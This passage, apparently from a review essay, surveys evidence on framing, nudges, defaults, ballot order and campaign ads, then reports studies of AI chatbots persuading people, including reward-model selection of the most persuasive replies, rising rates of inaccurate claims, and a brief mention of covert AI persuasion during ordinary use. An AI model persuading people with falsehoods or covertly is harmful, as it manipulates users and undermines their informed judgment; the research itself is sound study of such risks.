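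Kühberger doubts that this defence extends to equivalence framing, since it is hard to justify preferring a project with a 70% chance of success to one with a 30% chance of failure. Both descriptions give an investor the same reasons. Agamemnon's two descriptions give him different reasons, obedience and love for his child, so his case is closer to emphasis framing.

Neil Levy defends people's responses to nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, without banning any option or changing its cost. In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), he argues that nudges give people reasons because they work as implicit recommendations. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out is, in effect, advising them to join.

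Some psychological evidence supports this reading. Leong and colleagues cite a 2006 explanation that people stick with defaults because they take the default to be the option policymakers favour. Wording can convey a recommendation too. Speakers were more likely to describe a research team by its failure rate when the team was obviously inept, and in another study participants gave less money to teams described by their failures. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) regard framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. But how reasonable it is to follow a recommendation depends on who makes it. An employee who accepts a default pension plan is reasonable if her employer knows about pensions and has her interests at heart, and much less so if the employer earns a commission on the plan.

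### When the wording is random or insincere

The defence from leakage works only if the speaker's choice of words depends on the facts. If a speaker tosses a coin to choose between "half full" and "half empty", each phrase is equally likely whatever the glass held before. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the listener's belief should not change.

Framing experiments assign wordings at random, so the version a participant sees carries no information about the disease. She doesn't know this, and interprets the wording as if someone had chosen it for a reason. Her response can be wrong even if it is sensible given what she knows.

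To test the defence properly, researchers would have to tell people that chance had picked the words. Schwarz and colleagues did something similar in 1991. They gave people a description of a man who sounded like an engineer and told them he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. People who believed that a psychologist had written the description put the chance that he was an engineer at about 76% on average, compared with about 40% for those who believed that a computer had picked the sentences at random from a larger file. People evidently care how the words they read were chosen. But this experiment concerned the content of a description, not a choice between equivalent wordings, so it doesn't show that people would completely ignore wording chosen by a coin toss. Leakage also doesn't explain why an absurd anchor, such as the question of whether Gandhi died before the age of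 9, shifts people's estimates.

Insincere speakers are a greater danger, because a listener may be unable to spot them. Leong (2018) found that speakers chose informative wordings when they were cooperating with their listeners, but a seller has other aims. If a butcher prints "75% lean" on every packet because it sells more beef, shoppers can't learn from the phrase how his beef compares with other butchers'.

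Suppose that half of the speakers in the example of the glass are honest and use the two phrases as before. The other half want the listener to believe that the glass was full, and always say "half empty". The probability of hearing "half empty" is now:

- if the glass was full before: (0.5 × 0.70) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.85
- if it was not: (0.5 × 0.40) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.70

The likelihood ratio falls from 1.75 to about 1.21, so a listener who knows about the schemers should move from 50% to about 55%. A listener who thinks everyone is sincere will still move to 64%, about nine points too far, by an inference that would be correct if all the speakers were honest. If every speaker were a schemer, she should not move at all.

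Leakage therefore makes it reasonable to trust wording only if the speaker is sincere. An honest speaker and a schemer can use exactly the same phrase, so a listener has to judge sincerity from something else, such as what the speaker stands to gain.

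## Do the effects last, and do they matter outside experiments?

Voters usually know what a politician stands to gain from a choice of words and hear from a rival as well, but most framing experiments present only one side. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions (by convention, a Cohen's d of around 0.5). Effects on behaviour were negligible. In the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames, the effects of framing were small.

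Much of this research concerns emphasis framing, which can convey information as well as emphasis, so the medium-sized effect on attitudes does not measure overpersuasion. In a 2015 working paper, Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus tried to separate the information in a frame from its emphasis, and concluded that the information changes opinions more.

### When the other side answers

Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) ran the best-known experiments on competing frames. One asked people about a proposal to limit a city's growth. Some had first read that the limit would protect open space, some that it would raise housing costs, and some both. Others read arguments that people in an earlier test had rated as weak. A single strong frame moved opinion considerably. Two opposing strong frames left opinion close to where it would have been with neither, but a strong frame outweighed an opposing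 weak one. How often people read a frame mattered less than how strong it was.

Competition therefore protects people only if both sides have a strong frame. Even then, the better case may lose, because "strong", as in research on the elaboration likelihood model, means only that people found the message convincing.

In 2010, Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to whichever message they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the same evidence should make no difference, so this order effect is better evidence of a mistake than the effect of a single frame is. It also favors the side that speaks last before a vote.

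Chong and Druckman, however, report in *Counter-Framing Effects* that people who are motivated to form a strong opinion when they first hear about an issue tend to defend it against later frames, so the side that reaches them first can have the advantage. Their opinion may still be wrong, since they formed it from a one-sided message.

Conversation can also remove a framing effect. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) gave people an article on campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The framing effect disappeared among people who then discussed the issue with readers of the other article, but survived among those who talked only with others who had read the same article. Ten days later, the effect had faded in this second group too.

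The effects of television advertising can fade just as quickly. In the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomise where and when its early advertisements ran. Support for Perry rose sharply in places with heavy advertising, but most of the gain had gone within a week or two. Messages with more substance seem to last longer. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) had people read newspaper opinion pieces and found that much of the change in their views remained a month later. (Researchers have begun to test how long persuasion by AI lasts too, including in an eight-week experiment on persuasion slipped into ordinary use of a tool.)

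Real issues also differ from experimental ones in that people often already have a side. *Framing Effects* describes an experiment by Michael Bechtel and colleagues (2015) during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Frames and party cues moved voters closer to the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favored. On an issue like that, a frame may do little more than remind people that there is a contest.

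### How much the form of a message matters

Persuaders must choose what form a message takes, such as whether to tell a story or quote statistics. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of such choices, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median difference in persuasiveness between two forms of a message was r = 0.10, or d ≈ 0.20.

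That figure measures how much more persuasive one message was than the other. It doesn't measure whether either of them worked. The difference would be zero if a funny leaflet and a serious one each persuaded half their readers.

O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, which is the range in which the result of the next similar study would probably fall. A confidence interval instead shows where the *average* is likely to be. With enough studies, researchers can know the average very precisely and still be unable to predict which form will be more persuasive in the next study. In 28 of the 30 cases, the prediction interval included zero, so the form that was better on average could easily do worse in a new study. The table shows some of the results. A positive r means that the first form was more persuasive.

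| Choice | Comparisons | Average r | Plausible range for the next study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative political advertisement | 27 | −0.010 | −0.423 to 0.406 |
| Two-sided or one-sided message | 107 | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 |
| Gain or loss wording | 165 | 0.016 | −0.149 to 0.180 |
| Story or no story | 34 | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| Metaphor or literal language | 91 | 0.070 | −0.119 to 0.254 |
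| Humour or no humour | 58 | 0.119 | −0.300 to 0.500 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
| Disrupt-then-reframe or reframe only | 14 | 0.287 | 0.225 to 0.347 |

More evidence and stronger arguments are near the top of the list, but the most dependable technique, disrupt-then-reframe, looks like an irrelevant cue. A seller first makes a request in an odd way, for example by giving the price in pennies, and then immediately adds that it is a bargain. The technique has worked consistently, although the 14 comparisons involved only 1,106 people in total. It mostly gets people to agree to a request from a stranger, and it probably would not change anyone's opinion of a policy.

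Whether r = 0.10 is small depends on what is at stake. It corresponds to a gap of 55% to 45% when opinion is evenly divided, using Kühberger's conversion for the disease problem, and a gap that size would matter in a political campaign. The gap for gain and loss wording, which has the most studies, is less than two percentage points. However, most of the evidence comes from answers people gave soon after reading, and O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that even these averages may be too high if studies with weak results never became available.

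O'Keefe and Hoeken found little sign that the right form depends on the audience, or that averages hide large effects in particular circumstances. When they specified one condition, such as the medium or the sex of the audience, the median difference was 0.07, and 97% of the prediction intervals included zero. With two conditions, the figures were 0.06 and 99%. For instance, stories had a significant average advantage in print (r = 0.055), but the plausible range for the next study still went down to −0.127. They could examine only conditions that earlier researchers had recorded and that had at least ten results, so a less common combination might still matter.

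### Gain and loss wording in cancer messages

A health service can tell people what they gain from a cancer test or what they lose by skipping it. *Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors* (Ainiwaer, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 24 randomised trials of the two wordings, with 11,637 participants. It examined attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately, and distinguished prevention, such as protecting skin from the sun, from detection, such as mammograms.

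The wording made no significant difference to attitudes towards prevention (a standardised difference of 0.02) or detection (−0.05), or to intentions (−0.05 and 0.02 respectively). The only data on behaviour were about screening for breast and cervical cancer, from six studies with 3,071 people, and here the loss wording did better. The odds of going for screening were 0.76 times as high after the gain wording as after the loss wording (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.90). If half the people who read the loss wording were screened, about 43% of those who read the gain wording would be, a difference of seven percentage points.

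Amsalem and Zoizner found the reverse in politics, where framing affected attitudes but hardly affected behaviour. We can't conclude from the review that the loss wording got women to the clinic without changing their minds, because none of the six behaviour studies contributed to the results for attitudes or intentions. Those results came from different people who read different messages. With so few studies, one or two unusual trials could also account for much of the behaviour result.

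Ainiwaer and colleagues say that the advantage of the loss wording weakens with time, but their figures don't show this. The odds ratio was 0.76 for screening within six months and 0.73 after that, so the estimated advantage was slightly larger later. The later result was not statistically significant because the data were sparser and the confidence interval wider (0.49 to 1.11), so it is still unclear whether the effect lasts.

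### How estimates of nudges shrank

Research on nudges shows how much a published average can exaggerate an effect. Many nudges, such as reminders, give people useful information, so they are not irrelevant cues. But researchers have tested nudges outside laboratories on an unusually large scale, so we can compare the published effects with those found in practice.

Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, with over two million participants, and found a corrected average effect of d = 0.43. They saw signs of publication bias and calculated that the true effect could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias, and estimated the effect at 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

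The studies covered everything from cafeteria layouts to tax letters, and their results varied a great deal, so the average of 0.04 may combine a few effective nudges with many useless ones. Corrections for publication bias also become less reliable when effects vary this much, as they do for risky-choice framing.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided the need for such a correction by obtaining the complete records of two American organisations that run nudge trials for governments. The records covered 126 trials and 23 million people, including unpublished trials. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. They attribute roughly 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by the small size of the academic trials, and most of the rest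 to differences in the nudges themselves.

If research on other cues had the same problem, many of the averages in this field would be several times too high. The Many Labs estimate for the disease problem is less likely to be inflated than most, because the project reported every result. But it measures answers to a hypothetical question, and there is no comparable archive of government trials for equivalence framing.

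### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect when a person does nothing. Defaults have much larger effects than most nudges. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.68, though effects varied widely and some defaults had none. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation rose from less than half to 86%, and many employees kept the contribution rate and fund the company had chosen.

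The effect of a default can last for years and still be smaller than it first appears. James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine workplace savings plans, accounting for people who left their jobs and withdrew their savings. They found that automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6% of income in the long run.

Organ donation has a similar gap. Countries that presume consent record far more people as willing donors than countries that ask donors to register, but the number of transplants, which also depends on hospitals and families, differs much less.

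A default can also work without changing anybody's opinion. An employee may stay in the pension plan because she takes the default as advice from her employer, or because she never opened the letter. In the second case she saves money without being persuaded of anything, so a large default effect is not evidence that wording could change people's beliefs by a similar amount.

### The order of names on a ballot

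Elections provide a cleaner test of an irrelevant cue, because a candidate's place on the ballot is unrelated to her merits when a lottery decides it. Since 1975, California has listed candidates for statewide offices according to a randomly drawn alphabet. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) analysed the state's elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first had no detectable effect on the vote shares of major-party candidates. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, it raised their shares by one to three percentage points. In nonpartisan races, the gain was about three points.

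The pattern suggests that voters rely on ballot order when they lack more useful information, such as a party label. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant (2013) found that in Californian elections for city councils and school boards, candidates listed first won office four to five percentage points more often than they would have if the order had not mattered.

The order of names on a ballot influences voters as they choose, so unlike a campaign advertisement, its effect has no time to fade and opponents can't answer it. Some states rotate the names so that each candidate comes first on an equal share of the ballots. Individual voters are still just as susceptible to the order, but the advantage cancels out in the total vote.

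### The wording of a referendum

Everyone in a referendum votes on the same question, so no randomised experiment can show how they would have voted if it had been worded differently. The UK's Electoral Commission, an independent public body, tests the proposed question beforehand. It interviews members of the public, holds discussion groups and asks plain-language experts for advice.

For the 2014 Scottish independence referendum, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission found that "Do you agree" could lead people towards a yes, so the question on the ballot paper became "Should Scotland be an independent country?" For the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the question in the government's bill was "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes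 and no. The Commission objected that this mentioned only one of the two outcomes. The final version mentioned both, and voters chose between "remain" and "leave".

Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, so a switch by just under 2% of voters would have changed the result. The acquiescence surveys suggest that even fairly careful respondents lean towards "true" by about two and a half points, which would have been enough. But the lean towards yes was probably much smaller in the referendum, because British voters had been through months of campaigning on a question that divided families, while the surveys covered rumours and political facts that many people had barely considered. Nobody can say whether it would have changed the outcome. The Commission's interviews can show that a question sounds biased, but not how many votes the bias would change.

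### Campaign advertising

Researchers can, however, measure how an advertisement affects the way people say they will vote. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed real campaign advertisements to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments over 29 weeks. A control group watched a car insurance advertisement. On average, a political advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed their stated vote by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect was small regardless of whether the advertisement attacked or praised a candidate, who paid for it, or which party the viewer supported.

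These experiments used advertisements that professional campaigns had already polished, so the lack of variation might only mean that nobody had paid to broadcast the bad ones. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) examined a broader range in the archive of Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for campaigns. The archive contained 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. It included every result, so publication bias could not skew the findings.

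The differences between advertisements were again small, but Hewitt and colleagues considered them large enough to matter to a campaign. Popular theories of persuasion did poorly at predicting which advertisements would work, and a feature that helped in one election could make no difference in the next. O'Keefe and Hoeken's wide prediction intervals also suggest that a feature's effect varies from one message to another. Persuaders therefore can't rely on general rules about form, but with enough money they can test dozens of versions and broadcast the best.

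Tests on viewers who have just watched an advertisement don't measure whether the effect lasts. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments on direct campaign contact, such as letters, calls and visits, and their best estimate of its persuasive effect in general elections was zero. Early contact sometimes changed opinions when researchers measured them straight away, but that effect was gone by election day.

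### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier uses findings like these in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) to argue that people are hard to mislead. He reasons that humans could not have come to depend so heavily on communication if listeners had been easy to exploit. He thinks they therefore developed open vigilance, the habit of checking a message against what they already believe and asking whether its source is competent and well-meaning. For example, Nazi propaganda worked best in parts of Germany with a history of antisemitism and could backfire elsewhere. False beliefs do spread, but in his view they mostly appeal to people already inclined to accept them, many of whom never act on them.

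Mercier's argument is strongest for messages meant to get people to give up something they care about, and weaker for cues that don't look like an attempt to persuade. A voter who distrusts every politician may still be a little more likely to choose the first name on a ballot, because the order of names isn't a claim she can check. Repetition can also make a statement more believable, even to people who know enough to recognize that it's false.

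Coppock reaches a similar conclusion in a different way in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). Across many survey experiments, he finds that people who receive persuasive information change their views slightly in the direction of that information. Supporters and opponents of a policy move by about the same amount, so they end up about as far apart as before. The Swiss voters look like an exception, but that experiment included party cues, and Coppock distinguishes information from signals about which side a person's group is on.

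Parallel updating is consistent with people being reasonable listeners, but it can't prove that they are. If an elegant typeface moved everyone two points towards a claim, supporters and opponents would also move in parallel, and both would have moved two points too far. Coppock's results are good evidence that people don't ignore arguments from the other side, but they don't show whether people give each argument the right weight.

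The usual reply to both authors is that small effects can still decide a close contest. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, out of about six million. An advertisement that shifted votes there by 0.7 points, the average in the 2016 experiments, would have moved about 42,000 votes if it had reached every voter on the last day. If it had reached a tenth of them and half of its effect had faded, it would have moved about 2,100, almost four times the margin.

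The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the effect is real and that the other side did nothing. When both campaigns advertise heavily, their effects largely cancel, and only the imbalance matters. Almost any small factor, such as the weather, could have decided a race that close. To exploit this, a persuader would need to know in advance which race would be close and reach voters there with something the opponent couldn't match.

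A better reply is that an average effect near zero can hide real effects in particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* points out that studies of online campaigns often report no effect on average and don't look further. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) did, in an experiment with two million voters in five closely fought American states. An almost $9 million advertising programme against Donald Trump in 2020 had no detectable effect on overall turnout. But turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. Both changes helped Biden, although neither was large enough to decide any but the closest of those states.

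## When an AI argues its case, does substance or surface do the persuading?

In the 2016 experiments, a campaign advertisement changed stated votes by less than one percentage point on average, while a short conversation with an AI system can change a policy opinion by about ten points on a 0 to 100 scale. Votes and policy opinions are different outcomes, but the gap is wide enough to need an explanation.

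*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments and was published in *Science* in December 2025. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted in writing with one of 19 large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the chat. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference between participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

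Conversation made the model GPT-4o more persuasive. People who talked with it moved by about nine points, while people who only read a 200-word message it wrote moved by 6.1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States, but their experiment was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

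### What made a model more persuasive

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. But size was a poor guide to persuasiveness among the big companies' own models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. It also moved people 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version did. Those two versions are probably the same size, so the difference came from post-training, the further training a developer adds after the initial stage.

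Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received participants' opening ratings and their reasons for them, and others were trained on data that included people's age, gender and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than one point. Argyle and colleagues similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

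Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was "Be as persuasive as you can". Others told the model to use a strategy from psychology or campaigning, such as storytelling, or to concentrate on facts and evidence. The prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. Two of the better-known strategies did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask questions and listen without judging. These strategies may still work when people use them, since a listener might not believe in a chatbot's sympathy.

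Finally, the researchers trained some models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations made it barely more persuasive (0.26 points, not significant). Adding a reward model, which scores another model's answers, worked better. Developers normally use reward models during training, but the researchers used this one during the conversation itself. They had trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, and at each turn it picked the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies.

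| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Information prompt | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Next-best prompt | 1.37 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, companies' own models | 0.63 | 9.8 |

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in a July 2025 preprint that the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about six points to nine. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't need a large company's resources.

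The successful changes tended to increase the number of fact-checkable claims the models made. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among the companies' own models.

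However, the number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive a model is. The reward model made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those extra claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. That rate comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to training, but the reward model probably also improved the replies in ways other than adding claims.

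### The loss of accuracy

An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Under the information prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitation training improved accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make the models more persuasive.

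The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt, personalisation and training. It was 15.9 points on average, and about 26 among people who had started out disagreeing. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, across the whole study. A participant therefore received about 16 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones, instead of about five and one.

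The falsehoods may have helped to persuade people, or they may just have come along with the demand for more facts. To find out, the researchers told one model to use invented information. It was no more persuasive than before (a change of −0.73 points, p = 0.157), but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A more telling result is that, across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict any extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

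### Taking the facts away

If facts persuade people, an AI that can't use them should persuade less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant chatted with a bot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the share who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 points higher after a pro-Harris bot than after a pro-Trump one. The corresponding gap for Donald Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada and Poland, the gaps ranged from 6.3 to 9.8 points. These figures compare bots arguing for opposing candidates, so each bot's own effect was smaller.

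Some of the Canadian and Polish bots had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. The difference was large for the bot that supported the Canadian Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. It increased the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points with facts and by 2.5 points without them.

However, this was only one of four candidates. For Mark Carney in Canada and both candidates in Poland, leaving out facts made no significant difference to how people said they would vote. The Polish experiment was less able to detect a difference because it split participants among four versions of the instructions. The experiments therefore support the idea that facts mattered for one candidate, and leave the question open for the other three. A bot that avoids facts probably also sounds vaguer and less well informed, so even the one significant result, in Canada, could be partly due to the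 impression the bot made.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so they could have treated everything they read as one side's case. People would not have this warning if an AI tool covertly tried to persuade them during ordinary use.

### Champions, canvassers and a throttled AI

An AI can write out facts faster than anyone can type them, which should give it an advantage over human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured that advantage in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first three covered ten British policy proposals. Participants exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and were not told which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.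 The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all were instructed to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in the levers study.

The weakest human group was 132 ordinary people from an online research platform. A second group was roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed in a three-week tournament on the same platform to change strangers' minds. They went on to face the AI, with a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation.

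The third group were 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The last group were 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

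| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers made 318 estimates for individual human persuaders outside the canvassing firm. Even the highest, for a coached debater, was four points below the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader, depending on the group.

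Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they studied the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could stop at any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation, but they became only one point more persuasive, a gain that was not statistically significant. An analysis that estimated the AI's effect separately in each experiment put its lead over the debaters at 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

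The researchers then made the AI's messages shorter and slower. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the restrictions, the AI averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of zero (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

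The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's advantage extended to behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI had instructions to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Although the stakes were tiny, the experiment measured how much money people gave up instead of their responses on a slider.

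### What the AI's lead depended on

Throttling reduced the average number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven points, and the AI even seemed more human. We would expect this pattern if throttling mainly deprived people of information.

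The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 experimental conditions, human and AI (R² = 0.89). Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, people and AI did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were. Persuasion was also more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words, which is evidence against length alone as the explanation.

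Tone didn't explain the AI's lead either. In an earlier study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, an AI beat paid human persuaders partly because its language carried more conviction, particularly through "maximisers", words such as "completely" that put a claim in its strongest form. But in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems used fewer maximisers, boosters (another kind of emphatic wording) and hedges than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's lead. Human persuaders also did no better when they said they had relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening instead of facts.

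The experiments varied speed and length but never the number of claims alone. Someone who waits 92 seconds for a short reply also has more time to think of objections. With only 13 group averages, a high R² is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The number of claims doesn't explain well why the debaters tied with the throttled AI. The debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 claims, which implies that they went from roughly three claims per conversation to between four and five, while the throttled AI made about 12. When the AI's claims fell to a third, from 37 to 12, it lost 4.2 points. If the same relationship held at lower counts, the debaters should have trailed the throttled AI by about three and a half points. Perhaps they chose better claims, or persuaded people with reasoning that contained no factual claims to count.

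### Weighing claims or counting them

A fact-checkable claim persuades through its substance only if the listener considers what it says, rather than just noticing how many such claims there are. Suppose an AI argues that a new appointments system will shorten hospital waiting times, and lists results from a dozen cities. One listener becomes more confident because several of the cities resemble hers. Another remembers none of the results but concludes that anyone with so many facts must be right. Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students may have reasoned the same way when given nine weak arguments.

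Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations for the effect of the number of claims, and say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little persuasion. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener. Or listeners may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Only under the third explanation would people be responding to a cue rather than to content.

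The results on accuracy may seem to suggest that surface cues do the persuading. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² = 0.75 instead of 0.89). Participants were also hardly more inclined to think their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot.

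Someone who weighs every claim carefully would also produce the accuracy results if she couldn't tell which claims were false. If the AI invents a city where waiting times fell by a third, and she has no way to check, the invention should persuade her as much as a real result would. Her mistake, if she made one, was trusting the source too much. The accuracy results therefore show that listeners are poor fact-checkers, but they don't show that listeners are counting claims instead of weighing them.

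Bayes' rule shows why counting the facts in an argument could be a sensible habit with people and a bad one with AI. In an invented example, a human advocate can recall ten supporting facts 40% of the time if the appointments system works, and 20% of the time if it doesn't, because facts are harder to find for a bad idea. Hearing ten facts then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a listener who started at 50% should move to 67%, even if she ignores what the facts are. An AI can find ten supporting facts almost every time, whether or not the system works, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and she learns almost nothing from the number of facts. She has to judge their quality instead, knowing that the AI has left out everything on the other side. If she counts an AI's facts as she would count a person's, she will be overpersuaded even if all of them are true.

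Other results are relevant to the three explanations, but they don't settle which is right. One explanation is that a longer list is more likely to contain the right argument for each listener. This works best if listeners differ a lot in what convinces them, but then models that knew something about the listener should have gained more than 0.43 points in the levers study. The small gain counts somewhat against this explanation, though the models may just have been unable to work out which arguments would suit which listeners.

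The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). People who know little have more to learn from new facts but are also less able to weigh them, so we would expect this difference whether substance or surface does the persuading.

The researchers in the levers study leaned towards substance, arguing that their results fitted theories in which people respond to substantive information, including the elaboration likelihood model. They also cited work on campaigns that describes voters as "quasi-Bayesian". But the elaboration likelihood model also allows for counting, and Hackenburg and colleagues are right to leave that possibility open in their later paper.

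### What was left after ten months

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions based on careful thought last longer than opinions based on cues, so how long opinion changes last is another test of whether substance or surface produced them. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the four experiments to a follow-up survey. Of the participants in the first three, 2,782 rated the policy proposals again five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months).

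| | Straight after | At follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

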